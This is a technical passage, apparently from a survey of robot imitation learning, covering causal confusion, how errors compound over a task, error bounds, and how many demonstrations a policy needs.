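The copycat problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, because a driver who braked a moment ago for a pedestrian is usually still braking. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a pedestrian alone does not make the network stop. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian instead.

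Recordings alone may not be enough to identify which input causes the driver's action. Switching the light on by hand would show that the light is not the cause, because the driver would not respond. In the notation of causal inference, the policy needs to model p(A | do(X)), the expert's action A when someone sets the input X, rather than p(A | X), the action that usually accompanies X.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Networks without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations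 or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play.

De Haan and colleagues had put the misleading input there deliberately. Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary histories can have the same effect. They used six simulated bodies, removed velocities from the observations and gave the policy two successive observations. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a two-legged walker, the prediction error was 0.0046 for the policy and 0.0247 for the expert. The walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action, and some copies of a running robot never started to move. (Idle frames in the recordings, as in Cowling's study, can have the same effect.)

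Policies with more predictable actions generally earned less reward. Poor performance may partly explain the predictability, since a robot that is stuck for some other reason also repeats its actions. The history still improved the reward in five of the six tasks. The running robot's average reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert.

### Removing or masking inputs

An engineer who knows which input is misleading can leave it out. Kieto did not give the driving policy its past throttle, brake and steering commands, but the input still included speed and acceleration over five frames. A network could infer much of the past throttle and braking from these. Leaving out the whole history would remove the problem, but it would also remove information the policy needs.

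A compromise is to blank out older observations at random during training, so that the policy can't depend on them entirely. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, this did worse than leaving the history intact in five of six tasks. For images, the OREO method groups pixels into objects and hides whole objects at random. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a person looked to steer the network towards relevant parts of the image. Combining it with OREO worked better than OREO alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to work out which inputs to mask, without asking the expert anything further. Its experiments covered only two small simulated tasks.

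### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' own method searches for the right mask by trial. A mask G has a one for each input the policy may use and a zero for each it may not. They train one network for all masks at once:

$$\pi_G(x) = f_\theta\big([x \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

Here x ⊙ G sets the masked inputs to zero, and training draws a new random G each time. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion masks, too many to test each one. Instead, the method runs the policy with a sampled mask, records the total reward, and fits a linear model whose weights show which inputs are associated with higher reward. Later runs more often sample the masks that the model predicts will earn more. In the two control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of runs. In the three games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and the method matched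 the unconfounded policy in two of them.

A second version asks the expert what to do in states where the policy's actions differ most from mask to mask. It worked in the control tasks but not in the games. Both versions need inputs that represent causes separately from things that merely occur with them. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task together, its reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The trial runs are also risky because some masks hide inputs that matter. For example, a driving policy that ignores pedestrians can be tried safely only in simulation.

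### Removing information about the last action

Wen and colleagues need no trial runs. An encoder E condenses the history into a vector e, and a decoder F turns e into an action. A third network, the adversary D, tries to recover the previous action from e, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Removing all information about the previous action would be harmful, however, because the correct next action is usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the expert's current action. The encoder then gains nothing by removing what the two actions share and removes only the excess. With ℓ the squared error, the objective is

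$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e),a_t)\big] + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_e,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

Here μₑ is the mean of e before the encoder adds noise, and the middle term limits how much information e can carry.

On a simulated hopping robot, the adversary alone raised the error on held-out demonstrations from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Adding the information limit raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement with images as input, so the method's value for camera-based robots is unproven.

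### Past-token prediction

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Regression policies still copied their previous actions, and were more predictable than the expert. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, and by the same measure their actions depended on the previous ones 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Random sampling may explain some of this, since each new chunk of actions starts from fresh noise.

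Their remedy is to make the policy predict its past actions as well as its future ones. Training first fits the image encoder using short histories, then freezes it and stores its output for every frame. The action generator then learns to predict both sets of actions from long histories of these stored vectors. When it runs, the policy can sample several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past part best matches what the robot actually did. Sampling five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

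On four real tasks that need memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies with history and past-token prediction succeeded in 70% of trials on average. Policies without history succeeded in 15%, mostly because they lost count or chose the wrong object. Policies with history but without past-token prediction had success rates close to zero on three of the four tasks, and they typically failed by missing grasps or placing objects inaccurately.

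Past-token prediction strengthens a policy's dependence on past actions, while Wen and colleagues' adversary weakens it. The two methods are compatible if the aim is to match the expert's own dependence on the past, because without these methods, regression policies depend on past actions more than the expert does and diffusion policies depend on them less.

Action chunks may also reduce copying, since the last action is a poor guide to what the robot should do 50 steps later. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BPP*, using a task in which a robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They trained a classifier to predict that number from the policy's internal features. The classifier's error grew 7.2-fold from expert runs to the policy's own runs for policies trained on chunks of 10 actions, but only 2.9-fold for those trained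 on chunks of 50. Policies trained on the longer chunks also succeeded more often, even when the robot executed only 10 of the 50 actions.

### Whether longer histories now help

Agarwal and colleagues trained almost 200 diffusion policies with different history lengths, network designs and amounts of data. On tasks that need memory, longer histories helped once there was enough data to learn the handling involved. Grasp-and-return worked well with 12 demonstrations, but a version in which the robot pushes a block, which can slide off course, needed 48. With 24, long-history policies did worse than short-history ones. The long-history policies that managed the pushing usually returned the block to the correct side, so the difficulty was the pushing rather than the memory.

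On tasks that a policy can solve with a short history, the extra observations helped little. Policies lifted a cube equally well with every history length from 1 to 20 observations. When trained on 50 demonstrations, they fitted a square nut on a peg less reliably with long histories, but the drop was no longer statistically significant with 200 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, one design's held-out loss and success rate again both fell as the history grew.

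The network design also mattered. Torne, Tang and colleagues had used a diffusion transformer, and a similar one failed in many of the settings, which may explain part of the earlier pessimism. All the policies with a fixed history length predicted past actions, yet some still failed. Freezing the image encoder helped in most of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, but Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it did substantial harm. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

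For small datasets, Agarwal and colleagues start training with short histories and gradually add longer ones. This raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 over the best fixed-length training and made long-history policies perform as well as the best short-history ones. Each result is for the best of several saved versions from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

### Why a longer history needs more coverage

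If an observation can take m distinguishable values, a history of k observations can take up to mᵏ. Demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of these, and mostly the histories of runs that went well. A simple calculation shows what this means after a mistake. Suppose a policy makes a visible slip on 1% of steps, independently. The share of its inputs that contain at least one slip is

$$1 - 0.99^{k}$$

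If each observation independently has a 1% chance of being unlike the demonstrations, the chance that a history contains at least one such observation is 2% for a history of two and 55% for a history of 80. After the arm slips and returns to its path, a policy with a short history soon has only familiar observations in its input. With 80 observations, the slip remains in the input for 80 steps. These figures overstate the problem, because a network can treat similar histories alike, as Agarwal and colleagues' successful long-history policies show. But the policy has to learn which differences to ignore, and clean demonstrations contain few examples of them.

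Sobol Mark and colleagues tested whether better training targets could make up for missing coverage. They trained the password policy to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which it needed to remember. Its predictions became more accurate on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count using features that matched the true count only in the expert's histories.

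Their alternative shortens the history to a few key moments. An engineer lists the events that matter, such as a button press or an opened drawer, and a vision-language model finds the frames that show them. The policy then receives nearly the same input from two runs with different numbers of fumbled attempts. On four real tasks, success was 70% higher than with the best competing method. However, someone has to know in advance what the robot should remember, because the shortened history omits any event missing from the list.

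In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) use text instead of camera frames to represent the distant past. One part of their policy updates a written summary, such as a note that three bowls are in the top right cabinet, while another reads up to 54 seconds of recent camera frames. The system carried out kitchen tasks that needed up to 15 minutes of memory, without any special measure against copying. They suggest that large and varied training data may be the reason. The data included the robot's own runs and human corrections as well as demonstrations, so the result does not show that expert demonstrations alone would have been enough.

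### Why more of the same data may not remove a shortcut

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. If the two are always in the same position relative to each other, more demonstrations won't correct this, because relying on the bowl gives as low a training loss as looking for the cup. Datasets assembled from separate fragments can create similar correlations, which a later section discusses.

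Copying is a slightly different case because it is occasionally wrong. In the traffic-light example, it fails once in 600 steps. A hundred times as many recordings would not change that rate or the average loss from copying, so training would favor copying as strongly as before. But the network would also have a hundred times as many examples of a light turning green, and it could lower its loss further by learning them. This may be why extra data closed much of the gap for Agarwal and colleagues' long-history policies but did not fix all of de Haan and colleagues' confounded ones. Neither kind of extra recording shows the expert taking over from a car that has wrongly stayed stopped at a green light.

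## How single mistakes add up over a task

How much damage a mistake does depends on what the policy does next. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that steered a car in a racing game. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, yet the car failed three or four times a lap, and collecting more recordings did not fix this. A steering mistake put the car near the edge of the track, where the images looked unlike most of the training data, so another mistake became more likely.

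### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the loss from such chains of errors that grows with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose that actions are discrete, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the H steps.

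Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case, that step and every later one costs 1 where the expert would have paid 0. There are H − t + 1 such steps, which gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

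One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin. Since a run cannot lose more than H, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/H. The bound also treats every action as either right or wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially with H in physical control with continuous actions.

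A very simple problem can reach the bound. A car is either on a road or in a ditch. On the road, driving straight incurs no loss, and any other action puts the car in the ditch, where every step adds a loss of 1 and no action leads out. Suppose a policy errs with probability Hε at the first step and never errs after that. Its average error is ε, and its expected loss is Hε × H, or H²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a loss of the same form for an earlier example by Ross and Bagnell. If the policy's errors are spread evenly over the road instead, the expected loss is about half as large.

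Mistakes can add up even when the damage is reversible. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. The formula they quote matches a sequence of two symbols in which one error makes all later outputs wrong until a second error reverses it. With 500 items and an error rate of 0.001, the program makes about 92 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 if it always received the correct previous item.

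### A 500-step task

Cowling's ball task took about 500 steps. If a policy errs independently at each step with probability ε, the chance of a run with no mistakes is $(1-\varepsilon)^{500}$. The table also gives the average number of steps lost on the road with the ditch when the errors are spread evenly.

| Error per step | Runs without a mistake | Average steps lost | Bound H²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
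| 0.001 | 61% | 107 | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 12 | 25 |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A policy that agrees with the expert on 99.9% of steps thus makes a mistake in 39% of its runs.

Mistakes are independent if the chance of one at any step does not depend on what happened at the others. Real errors, however, tend to cluster. Two successive camera images are nearly identical, so a policy that misreads one will probably misread the next. At an error rate of 0.001, a policy tested along the expert's path makes 0.5 mistakes per run on average. If those mistakes came in bursts of 50, only 1% of runs would contain any. Without independence, we can conclude from ε only that the chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most Hε, here 50%. Errors can also cluster across runs. When the light in a warehouse changes, every robot there may start making the same mistake on the same day.

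The table's third column assumes that no mistake is recoverable. Bagnell suggests reading the horizon as the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. Ross and colleagues similarly define u as the most that one wrong action can add to a run's total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uHε. In the ditch example, u is as large as H, but it is small when an expert can straighten the car within a few steps. However, an engineer with only ordinary demonstrations can measure the error rate only in situations the expert reaches. A later section covers DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose for collecting the expert's actions in other situations.

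### Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

The quadratic bound takes the error ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) examined how far training can reduce this error in behaviour cloning with log-loss, the negative log-likelihood that action-token policies such as OpenVLA minimise. They found that mistakes need not add up over long tasks as much as the bound suggests.

The log-probability of a complete run τ, with states $s_h$ and actions $a_h$, is

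$$\log P^{\pi}(\tau) = \log P(s_1) + \sum_{h}\log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + \sum_{h} \log P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$$

Only the middle sum depends on the policy. As *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) points out, minimising the log-loss step by step therefore finds the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the distance between the policy's runs and the expert's. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance:

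$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \int \big(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\big)^2$$

It is 0 if two distributions of runs are identical and 2 if they have no runs in common. Suppose training chooses from a set Π of |Π| candidate policies, one of which behaves exactly like the expert, and the data contain n independent demonstrations. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the guarantee as

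$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi_E}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run cannot exceed this squared distance. In the 500-step example with ε = 0.001, the squared distance is 0.44 and the chance of a mistake is 0.39. If the total cost of a run lies between 0 and R, it follows that

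$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le \frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the chance of any departure is at most 2%, whether a run has 500 steps or 5,000.

For a task with a single pass-or-fail score, R is 1 and the loss does not grow with H. With dense rewards, where every step counts, R equals H and the bound grows linearly. This linear growth is consistent with the quadratic bound because a longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from. The chance of departing from the expert somewhere in a run is roughly Hε when it is small. If log-loss training keeps that chance near log|Π|/n, then ε is near log|Π|/(nH), and the quadratic bound H²ε comes to H log|Π|/n, which is linear in H.

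The calculation holds only if all steps share one set of parameters. If each step has its own parameters, there are only n examples for each, and log|Π| grows in proportion to H. With dense rewards, the growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. Sharing parameters across steps is one such assumption, and most robot networks satisfy it.

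The guarantee is weaker for a stochastic expert, one who acts differently on different occasions in the same situation. A different action is then not necessarily a mistake, and the policy has to learn how often the expert takes each one. In general, the loss is at most R times the Hellinger distance itself, rather than its square:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E) \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

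In the example with 1,000 candidates, the limit on the loss rises from 2% of R to 14%. With dense rewards, keeping the total loss below g takes about 2H² log(|Π|/δ)/g² demonstrations. Doubling the task's length therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, whereas it only doubles the number for an expert who never varies. Human demonstrators vary, so the quadrupling is the more relevant case for most robots.

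Foster, Block and Misra tested their theory by cloning trained networks in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in an Atari game. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's stayed roughly the same as the tasks grew longer. Cloning a trained network is a favourable test of the theory, since one network can usually imitate another more closely than it can imitate a person. They also tested text generation, in which each action is the next symbol. Longer texts may require a more complicated policy, which would raise the bound through log|Π|.

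### When no candidate policy matches the expert

According to Bagnell, assuming that the policy class contains the expert is far too strict. The assumption fails if the network is too small, or if the expert can see something the policy cannot, as Kieto's autopilot could. Theorists call this failure misspecification. Bagnell rules it out as the cause of the racing policy's failures, because a linear function of the screen image was adequate for that task.

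Rohatgi and colleagues show that log-loss training can amplify a small mismatch between the best candidate policy and the expert. In their example, the task has H steps, and the best candidate is within a squared distance of ε² from the expert, measured over complete runs. Training instead selects a policy whose squared distance is of order ε²H, up to a fixed maximum. At ε² = 0.001 and H = 500, the best candidate would be nearly indistinguishable from the expert, but the selected policy could be wrong in a large share of runs.

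Minimizing log-loss can also rule out a good candidate because of a single action. If a candidate gives an action zero probability and the expert takes it once, the loss is infinite, even if the candidate matches the expert in 9,999 out of 10,000 runs. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) extends the Hellinger bound to misspecified classes by adding a term that does not shrink as n grows. This term uses the χ²-divergence, which is very large when a candidate gives little probability to something the expert does. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small.

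Better training could avoid the amplification in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method whose result is only a constant factor worse than the best candidate, but it needs an optimisation that is impractical for real networks. They also prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, even one that queries the expert during training, has a worst-case factor proportional to H. Their repaired version of log-loss comes close to this limit but requires the probability the expert assigned to each action, which a human demonstrator cannot supply. For one simple class of models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better, under a standard assumption from cryptography. With only two possible actions, more computation can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any constant K.

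The way mistakes add up depends partly on how one measures the distance between the policy and the expert. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) argues for using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which log-loss training minimises. The KL divergence between two distributions of runs is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so a mismatch of 0.001 at every step adds up to 0.5 over 500 steps, before any amplification by the training method. Changing the measure alters where the task length enters the bound, but a policy with a fixed mismatch at each step still drifts further from the expert over a longer task.

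When the expert sees variables that are hidden from the policy, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recovers a bound of order H²ε if the observation history contains all the information in those variables. For example, a driver may brake for a cyclist who has just passed behind a van, and a policy that receives earlier camera frames could do the same. If the driver had heard the cyclist but not seen them, no amount of camera history would be enough.

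Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that a policy that cannot avoid all mistakes must interact with its environment to learn which ones are serious. Two policies may disagree with the expert equally often, one while crossing an empty table and the other while gripping a glass, and the log-loss does not distinguish between them. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result that, under misspecification, recordings alone can lack necessary information even when a task involves only one decision.

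### When the environment changes

The log-loss guarantee does not require a model of how the environment responds to actions, because those responses are the same for every policy and cancel in the comparison. The responses and the distribution of starting states must also stay the same after training, because the bound compares the policy's runs with the runs the expert would have made under the recorded conditions. If a robot moves to a more slippery floor, an action that was correct in every demonstration may lead to a situation that none of them contains. The guarantee does not apply on the new floor, even to a policy that had zero error on the old one.

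*Learning When to Stop* (2026) obtains guarantees for changed dynamics without trial runs in the new environment. It uses data from the original and new environments and allows the policy to stop. The engineer must therefore know where the robot will work and collect data there, so the method does not cover unexpected changes after deployment.

### Average loss and rare harm

The bounds on J limit an average over runs, and very different policies can have the same average. Suppose one policy loses a single step in every run of the 500-step task, while another matches the expert in 99.8% of runs and loses all 500 steps in the rest. Both have an average loss of 1. A fleet making 1,000 runs a day with the second policy would have about two complete failures a day. That may be acceptable if a failure leaves a parcel unsorted, but not if it crushes someone's hand.

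The cost scale can hide this difference. If no step can cost more than 1, a collision counts no more than a run in which the arm never moves. An engineer could assign the collision a cost of a million, but that would raise R to at least a million and weaken the bound correspondingly.

The Hellinger bound also limits the probability of individual events. If the expert never causes a certain kind of accident, the policy's chance of causing it in a run is at most the squared distance, even for a stochastic expert. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, however, it takes about 20 million demonstrations to lower that limit to one in a million. For a network with billions of weights, a bound based on counting candidates requires far more demonstrations. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how errors scale with data and horizon than of the safety of a particular robot.

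Some dangerous situations arise whatever the policy does. Suppose a child runs into the road in one out of 10,000 drives. A set of 1,000 recorded drives then has a 90% chance of containing no such event. A policy that ignores children but otherwise drives like the expert would match the expert in 99.99% of drives. A small average loss is therefore no evidence that a policy would brake for a child.

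Bagnell attributes part of the problem to a difference between control engineers, who often require a controller to work for all possible inputs, and machine learning, which aims for good average performance on the inputs that actually occur. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) tries to bring the two closer by using conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes. Over the worst 0.2% of runs, the first policy in the example above has an average loss of 1 and the second has an average loss of 500. The method calculates this kind of average for violations of stated limits on the system's state, and adds a penalty to the imitation loss when the average is too high. The engineer has to supply the limits and a range of conditions that the robot might meet.

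Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, limit the probability of harmful events directly. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. The underestimates add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. They also prove that the queries quickly become rarer. Both results hold even when the environment never resets after a mistake. But the demonstrator has to be available to answer the queries, and the limit does not protect against harm that the demonstrator often causes.

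## How many demonstrations a policy needs

Published figures range from a few dozen demonstrations to more than a million, largely because researchers count different things. Some count recordings of one task in one place, while others count the different objects and rooms recorded, or the recordings of other tasks used in pretraining. These quantities are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hundred more recordings at the same table teach a policy little about other tables.

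### One task on one table

Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the source of the ball-and-basket task in earlier sections, reports success rates on that task for five amounts of data. It is a preprint by one author at the company fysical.ai. One operator recorded all the demonstrations, with two red balls near the green one that the robot had to pick up. Cowling arranged 200 of them into nested sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, so that policies with the same amount of data learned from the same recordings. Most policies were trained several times on each set. Each trained model then attempted the task from ten fixed arrangements of the balls, with a limit of 30 seconds. The study included 1,340 scored rollouts in total.

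ACT and Diffusion Policy were not pretrained on robot data, although their image encoders were pretrained on ordinary photographs. SmolVLA and π0.5 were pretrained on many other robot recordings. The table gives successes out of total rollouts in the main comparison.

| Policy | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
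| π0.5 (action expert trained) | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy (idle start removed) | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Joint and camera recordings show at what stage the rollouts failed. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most rollouts but often lost it, and with 200 it reached the ball every time. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 rollouts but carried it in only 28 to 31. Failed grasps therefore explain why its success rate plateaued near 70%.

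For π0.5, which weights Cowling trained mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling first used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The additions had 2.7 million parameters, or 0.07% of the model. The LoRA models succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. Training the whole action expert on the same data for the same number of steps gave 130 successes in 200. The LoRA models had probably learned too slowly, since raising the learning rate tenfold took one of them from 0 to 5 successes in 10. Someone who tried only the first LoRA setup might have concluded that π0.5 needed far more than 200 demonstrations.

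The idle frames at the start of the recordings also distorted the results. Diffusion Policy hardly ever moved when trained on the unedited recordings, but it started in 135 of 150 rollouts after Cowling cut those frames. A control model trained on the unedited recordings and tested alongside the new ones failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts, so a change in the equipment probably doesn't explain the improvement. Lighting also affected the results. In a separate test at about the brightness of the recordings, models trained on unedited data started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dimmer light.

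SmolVLA learned from the unedited recordings, which began with a pause. Its success rate fell when it was trained on more than 50 demonstrations, because the arm more often failed to move. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the success rate was 66% with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200. Recording more demonstrations would not have fixed the failure to move, because each one would have begun with the same pause.

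### Retests and training length

In 12 cases, Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten arrangements. The two scores differed by an average of two successes out of ten, and one Diffusion Policy model scored 7 and then 2. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 pairs of rollouts, close to the 44 expected if each rollout were an independent draw at the model's average success rate. Two models tested ten times each have to differ by about six successes for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

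Even with 40 rollouts per entry, the study can't reliably detect differences below about 25 percentage points. π0.5 led ACT by 38 points with 12 demonstrations and 43 points with 25, both well above that threshold. ACT led by 18 points with 100 demonstrations and 15 points with 200, which are too small to detect reliably. A later section covers confidence intervals for such comparisons.

The flat parts of the curves are also hard to interpret because Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps. π0.5 passed over its data 31 times when it had 12 demonstrations but only 1.9 times when it had 200. Its plateau could mean that more data stopped helping, or that the model had too few training steps to learn from it. ACT's passes fell from 130 to 7.8, so either explanation could also account for its flat success rate between 100 and 200 demonstrations.

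Another possible reason π0.5 could not improve its grasp is that its vision-language model was frozen, so fine-tuning left those weights unchanged. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) tested the effect of freezing in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. On ten long tasks, π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time when they trained all its weights and 47% when they froze the vision-language model. On a set of shorter tasks, freezing lowered success by 23 percentage points to about 74%. These results make the explanation plausible for the real arm, but confirming it would require repeating the ball task with more of the model trained.

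Other recent benchmarks favour pretrained models. Cowling cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who compared four policies at following a surgical suture and found that π0 was the strongest and most data-efficient. Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on the same type of low-cost arm as Cowling, and the pretrained ones generally did better than ACT. Cowling suggests that the amount of data may decide such comparisons, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues used 160 demonstrations, and with that many ACT did at least as well as π0.5 on the ball task. A policy without robot pretraining may need more demonstrations to catch up on a harder task.

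### New objects and new rooms

All of Cowling's test positions lay within the area the demonstrations covered. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead tested policies only with objects or in environments missing from the training data. The claim that robot imitation follows scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the amount of data, comes mainly from this study. Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real arm.

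The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a pad. For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and a different object in each of 32 environments. They aimed for 120 demonstrations per object or environment, then trained Diffusion Policy on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or environments. Testers ran the policies in shuffled order and gave each step of the task up to three points. Dividing the total by the maximum gives a score between 0 and 1.

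The distance from a perfect score followed a rough power law:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{-a}$$

Here S is the score, X the number of objects or environments, and β and a are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a determines how fast extra variety helps. Fitting straight lines to the logarithms of the published scores gives these values of a:

| What varied in the training data | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
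|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Environments | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Both together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

At an exponent of 0.58, doubling the number of environments, each with a new object, removes about a third of the remaining gap.

Performance did not follow such a law as the number of demonstrations per setting increased. In an experiment with 16 environments and four objects in each, the pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations in total to 0.78 with 800, but was 0.73 with 6,400. Lin, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many environments as possible and collecting about 50 demonstrations with one new object in each.

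They checked this advice on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. With 32 environments per task, the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of rollouts in eight new environments. The rates for pouring and placing the mouse were 85% and 92.5%. Success rates varied widely between environments, however. Pouring succeeded every time in four of the eight test environments but only 40% of the time in one.

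Lin, Hu and colleagues used the fitted line to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, each with its own object. They did not test this prediction, which is fragile because the line was fitted to six points. Leaving out the policies trained on one and two environments raises the exponent to about 0.99 and lowers the prediction to about 300 environments.

### Later tests of the scaling law

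In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Diffusion Policy in simulation to insert pegs, stack blocks and roll a ball to a target, and varied how much error each task allowed. In all three tasks, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations.

This is probably consistent with the plateau that Lin, Hu and colleagues found. In the simulated peg task, the objects' positions, orientations and sizes varied at random, so extra demonstrations kept adding new situations. On a real table with the same bottle and mug, the fiftieth demonstration adds much less. Each point on the simulated curves comes from a single training run, so the exponents are approximate.

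The exponents depended strongly on the precision required. For a peg with 10 millimetres of clearance the exponent was 0.72, and with 4 millimetres it was 0.19. Xu and colleagues describe the number of demonstrations N needed for a fixed success rate as

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the finest clearance the system can approach with any amount of data. The required number grows without limit as P approaches c. With a camera on the wrist, c was 2.35 millimetres, and without it 3.85 millimetres. For a 4-millimetre peg, adding that camera may therefore save more work than a larger dataset would. The style of the demonstrations also changed c, for reasons that the next section takes up.

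Other scaling studies measure held-out error instead of success. *Mind to Hand* (2025) uses a formula in which data count for less each time they are repeated, and the formula's predictions closely match the error on held-out robot recordings. But lower held-out error doesn't always mean better performance on the robot. Lin, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning an image encoder with LoRA gave a lower error than training all its weights (0.0049 compared with 0.006) but a worse score on the robot (0.72 compared with 0.90).

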